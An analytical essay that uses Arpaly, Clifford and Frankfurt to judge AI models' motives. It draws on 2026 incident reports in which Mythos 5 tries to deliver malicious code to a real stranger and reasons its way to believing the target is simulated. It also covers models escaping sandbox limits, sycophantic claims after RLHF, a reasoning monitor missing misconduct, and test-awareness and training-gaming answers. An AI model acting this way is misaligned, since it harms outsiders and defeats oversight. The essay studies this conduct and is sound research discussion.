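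The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated that run with simulated tools. On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's log with a summary, and they edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the stranger was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of its task. But even with all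 16, it continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 therefore responds much more to a prohibition than to the facts that make the prohibited act wrong, as an obedient agent with no concern for outsiders would. But its obedience faded quickly. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

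### Whether "reckless" names an attitude

Anthropic defines recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. A combine harvester that doesn't stop for a fawn in the wheat has that propensity. Calling Mythos 5 reckless in this sense therefore describes a pattern of behaviour and doesn't by itself attribute an attitude to it. The Model Penal Code's definition would attribute one, because it requires awareness of the risk.

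There is some evidence that Mythos 5 was aware that its actions might affect real systems. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package to the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When researchers paused the run soon after it committed to the plan and asked about possible effects on real systems, it acknowledged them in up to 88% of its answers. That share later fell to almost zero, although evidence that the internet was real kept accumulating.

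Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

Part of that gap is reasonable. The instructions said there was no internet access, and people who expect a fire drill will assume that smoke is part of it. Models also do much of their training in simulated environments, which Anthropic suggests may bias them towards concluding that they are in a simulation.

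However, the errors that Järviniemi and colleagues found are hard to excuse this way. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about whether the stranger was real, all of which supported the conclusion that he was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was not a real person, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a real stranger, so this stranger couldn't be real. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

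Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive is completing the task. But a general bias towards "simulated" would also produce errors in one direction. We could separate the two explanations with a task that counts only if the customer is real. Motivated reasoning would then lead the model to find bad arguments that the customer *was* real, while a general bias would lead it to keep calling everything simulated.

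If the goal does drive the conclusions, the false belief is a poor excuse. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is safe, talks himself out of his doubts, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. The owner sincerely believed the ship was sound, but Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had formed that belief by stifling his doubts instead of examining the evidence. Mythos 5 did something similar under questioning. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

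I think the case for indifference is fairly strong here, at least on the dispositional theory of desire. Mythos 5 adjusted its actions to whatever helped with the task, and facts about the people it might harm had little influence on what it did. A sufficiently strong desire not to harm strangers would have changed its actions, so the absence of such a desire helps to explain the attack in the way that Altehenger and colleagues require.

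We know less about how far the indifference extends. All these incidents happened in exercises where the model was told to attack something, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In simulated coding jobs unrelated to security, Mythos 5 did try to get past the limits of its environment in about 60% of runs, but a model can do that without being indifferent to people.

### Indifference to the truth

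Critics also accuse chatbots of a more everyday indifference to the truth. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. They object to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations" because that suggests it is trying to describe the world and sometimes misperceives it.

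"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which isn't. Such intentions are hard to establish in a machine, so the paper's safer claim is that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. This is a rather weak criticism of ChatGPT itself. Fridge magnets have no concern for the truth either, and indifference to truth is a fault only in a speaker who can keep track of the truth and puts something else first.

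*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, offers a way to test for that. They compare what a model claims with what it seems to believe, judging by the probabilities it gives when asked directly, and define a bullshit index:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability that a statement is true, $y$ is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$ over many statements.

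Suppose a shopping assistant's probabilities that four products are waterproof are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it calls only the first two waterproof, the correlation is about 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it calls only the first and last waterproof, the correlation is zero and the index is 1, because its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. A consistent liar, which would call only the last two waterproof, also scores 0.01, as it should, because a liar's claims depend on the truth as closely as an honest person's do.

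Liang and colleagues found that training a model on people's ratings of its replies raised the index from about 0.38 to more than 0.6. In one shopping task, the model had no information about whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. Before this training, it claimed about a fifth of the time that the product had the feature, and afterwards it did so more than four-fifths of the time.

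These results are better evidence of indifference than chatbots' mistakes are. If the training had only given the model false beliefs, its claims would have followed those beliefs and the index would have stayed low. The results also suggest that the model put the customer's satisfaction first.

But a shop assistant whose manager has told him to talk up the stock would get a high score too, so the index can't rule out obedience. It also doesn't measure what happens when more is at stake. We could tell the AI assistant that the customer has a severe nut allergy and ask about a cake. If its claims about the ingredients then matched its beliefs, it would have some concern for the truth, or at least for the customer. If they matched only when the customer could check the label, it would be like Tesber, which brakes for pedestrians when there are witnesses.

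### Reasoning as a confession

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drives its actions, so our agent's sentence about "somebody's thesis" may not reveal its motive, though it looks like a confession. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

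Those models are old now, but the problem remains. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models reasoned explicitly about harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they continued the attack, depending on the model. So if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a risk, that is poor evidence that the model was unaware of it. Models' answers to questions are similarly unreliable evidence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read.

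Reasoning can also mislead people trying to catch misconduct. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses a language model to read transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In the internal research model's case, the reasoning helped, and the monitor would probably have missed the misconduct if the model hadn't written about the harm.

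Courts are more willing to accept an out-of-court statement if it damages the speaker's interests, because people rarely make such statements unless they are true. Similarly, a system's remark that "this is somebody's thesis" deserves more weight than its remark that "this is probably a duplicate", because only the second makes it easier to finish the job.

The rule works less well when a model reasons about the test itself. OpenAI reports that by the end of a stretch of reward training aimed at capabilities, a model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about how it was being tested that researchers struggled to answer simple questions such as "does the model think it is in training?"

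Researchers can sometimes check what a model writes by examining its activations. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, using natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English. Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions, but in 44 of these the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. When it answered questions, some translations described it as "building a justification for continuing". But translations can contain made-up content, and Mythos 5 was writing an argument for continuing, so that description may reflect only the text. Anthropic regards this evidence as weak.

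Such tools are still useful, as Anthropic points out, because they don't rely on the model's own account of itself. They can give us a reason to doubt a model's excuse, but their output is sometimes false, so to test a motive we still have to change the facts of the situation and see what the model does.

### Huckleberry Finn and the right reasons

Good conduct raises the same question of motive. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is helping Jim escape from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of his time and thinks he is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets off to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting runaways ask who is on his raft, he can't bring himself to do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong.

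Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck Finn deserves praise because an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not the agent believes it is right. Helping Jim is right because Jim is a person. Over weeks of travelling together, Huck has come to respond to Jim as a person, though he has no theory to justify it. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because cheating would be bad for business, also does the right thing, but his reason has nothing to do with what makes it right.

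Huck responds to Jim's humanity and not only to an unpleasant feeling. This matters because some readers think he acts only from a soft heart, and Arpaly would agree that squeamishness alone wouldn't earn him much credit.

Mythos 5 was the reverse of Huck. When asked about the attack, it often correctly judged that a real person would be harmed, and then it continued. If Huck still deserves credit for what he did despite his wrong verdict, then Mythos 5 deserves no credit for reaching the right one.

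Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) doubt that machines can act for the right reasons. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* compares a weapon that chooses its targets as well as any soldier with a soldier who fights in a just war and follows its rules, but does so because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. On one theory, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire, and on another, it requires taking some fact to count in favour of the act. They think a machine can do neither, so even a perfectly behaved weapon would not act for the right reasons.

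This depends on the claim that machines have no such states, and the evidence for that claim is weaker than it was in 2015. We find out which soldier is acting from hatred by asking what he would do if the facts were different, for instance if an enemy of that ethnic group surrendered. We can ask the same about a machine. Huck's case also makes the standard easier to meet, because Arpaly doesn't require him to be able to state his reason.

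Some of the restraint in the incidents deserves no praise. In a larger set of simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 never did. But GPT-5.5's main stated reason for not going through with an attack was practical obstacles, and holding back for that reason doesn't show any respect for the potential victim.

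The internal research model is a better candidate for praise, because it stopped attacking when it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic replayed the model from that moment, and it backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When the researchers replaced the company with a fictional one, it never backed down. It therefore mattered that the company was real, which is the right sort of reason to stop, but the model's concern was so weak that it deserves very little credit.

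### Acting well to protect one's future self

A newer kind of good conduct is harder to assess. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe routine tests by Apollo Research of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. Unprompted, the model sometimes reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced in training and become more likely in future, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be, and took this into account in its decisions.

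It seems admirable to avoid a bad action because you don't want to become the sort of agent who does such things. But on Arpaly's account, whether this has moral worth depends on why the model cares about its future conduct. If GLM-5.3 avoids cheating because later versions that cheated would harm their users, its reason is close to what makes cheating wrong. If it only wants its present goals to survive training, honesty is a means to that end, as fair prices are a means to profit for Kant's shopkeeper.

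Højmark and Newman say that GLM-5.3 appeared to think the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended, but that a model could protect bad goals in the same way. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of seeking reward. A real concern with that origin would still be the model's own, but the origin suggests that the model may reason this way because doing so used to earn reward. One test would be to convince the model that nobody will train on a particular run and see whether it cheats. If it does, it cared about the effects of training and not about cheating itself.

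OpenAI found similar reasoning in one of its internal models during training. In some cases, the model asked for its outputs to be excluded from training or for a run to receive a negative reward. These requests are better evidence of concern than restraint is, because a model motivated only by reward would have no obvious reason to ask for less of it. In other cases, the model considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

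A wish to protect its own good qualities could even lead a model to act badly. Suppose a model in training has to choose between the answer it believes is right and the one it thinks the grader expects. It reasons that giving the expected answer will stop training from removing its honesty. It then appears to dismiss this thought but gives the expected answer anyway.

If the thought about honesty explains the choice, the model gives an answer it thinks is wrong so that it can remain honest. A journalist who prints one false story to keep her job, because she thinks her replacement would print many, does something similar. She may care about the truth, but the story still misleads its readers, so we can't praise her for honesty in printing it. If the model did dismiss the thought, it probably gives the expected answer for the usual reason, that expected answers earn reward. Then it deserves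 no praise for caring about honesty, and the episode is only weak evidence against it. We might learn which explanation is right by replaying the episode many times, with and without the belief that the answer would affect training.

### Whether praise needs more evidence

Praising a model for concern takes more evidence than blaming it for indifference, because developers train models to behave well and a model may do so for many reasons besides concern for others. Suppose a model that cares about people treats them well in 99% of cases, and a model that only wants approval does so in 95%. If we start out thinking the two are equally likely, one good act raises the probability that we are dealing with the caring model from 50% to 51%. One bad act, once we have ruled out mistake and inability, lowers it from 50% to 17%. It would take about 39 good acts in a row to offset one bad act.

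To blame an agent for ill will, we have to show that it wanted to do harm, which takes about as much evidence as showing that it wanted to help. The 2026 incidents provide far less evidence than that.

A single good act can still be strong evidence of a good motive if the agent had every other reason not to do it. Huck Finn expected to go to hell for helping Jim escape slavery, so hardly anything but concern for Jim could explain it. A comparable act for a model would be protecting a stranger when this meant failing its task and nothing in its input suggested a test.

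That last condition is difficult to meet. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in Järviniemi and colleagues' recreation of the incident, but they think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. Researchers may be able to remove this suspicion. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic altered the activations of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to counter its awareness of being tested. If Opus 5.5 still left the stranger's project alone after such a change, we would have a much better reason to think that it cared about him.
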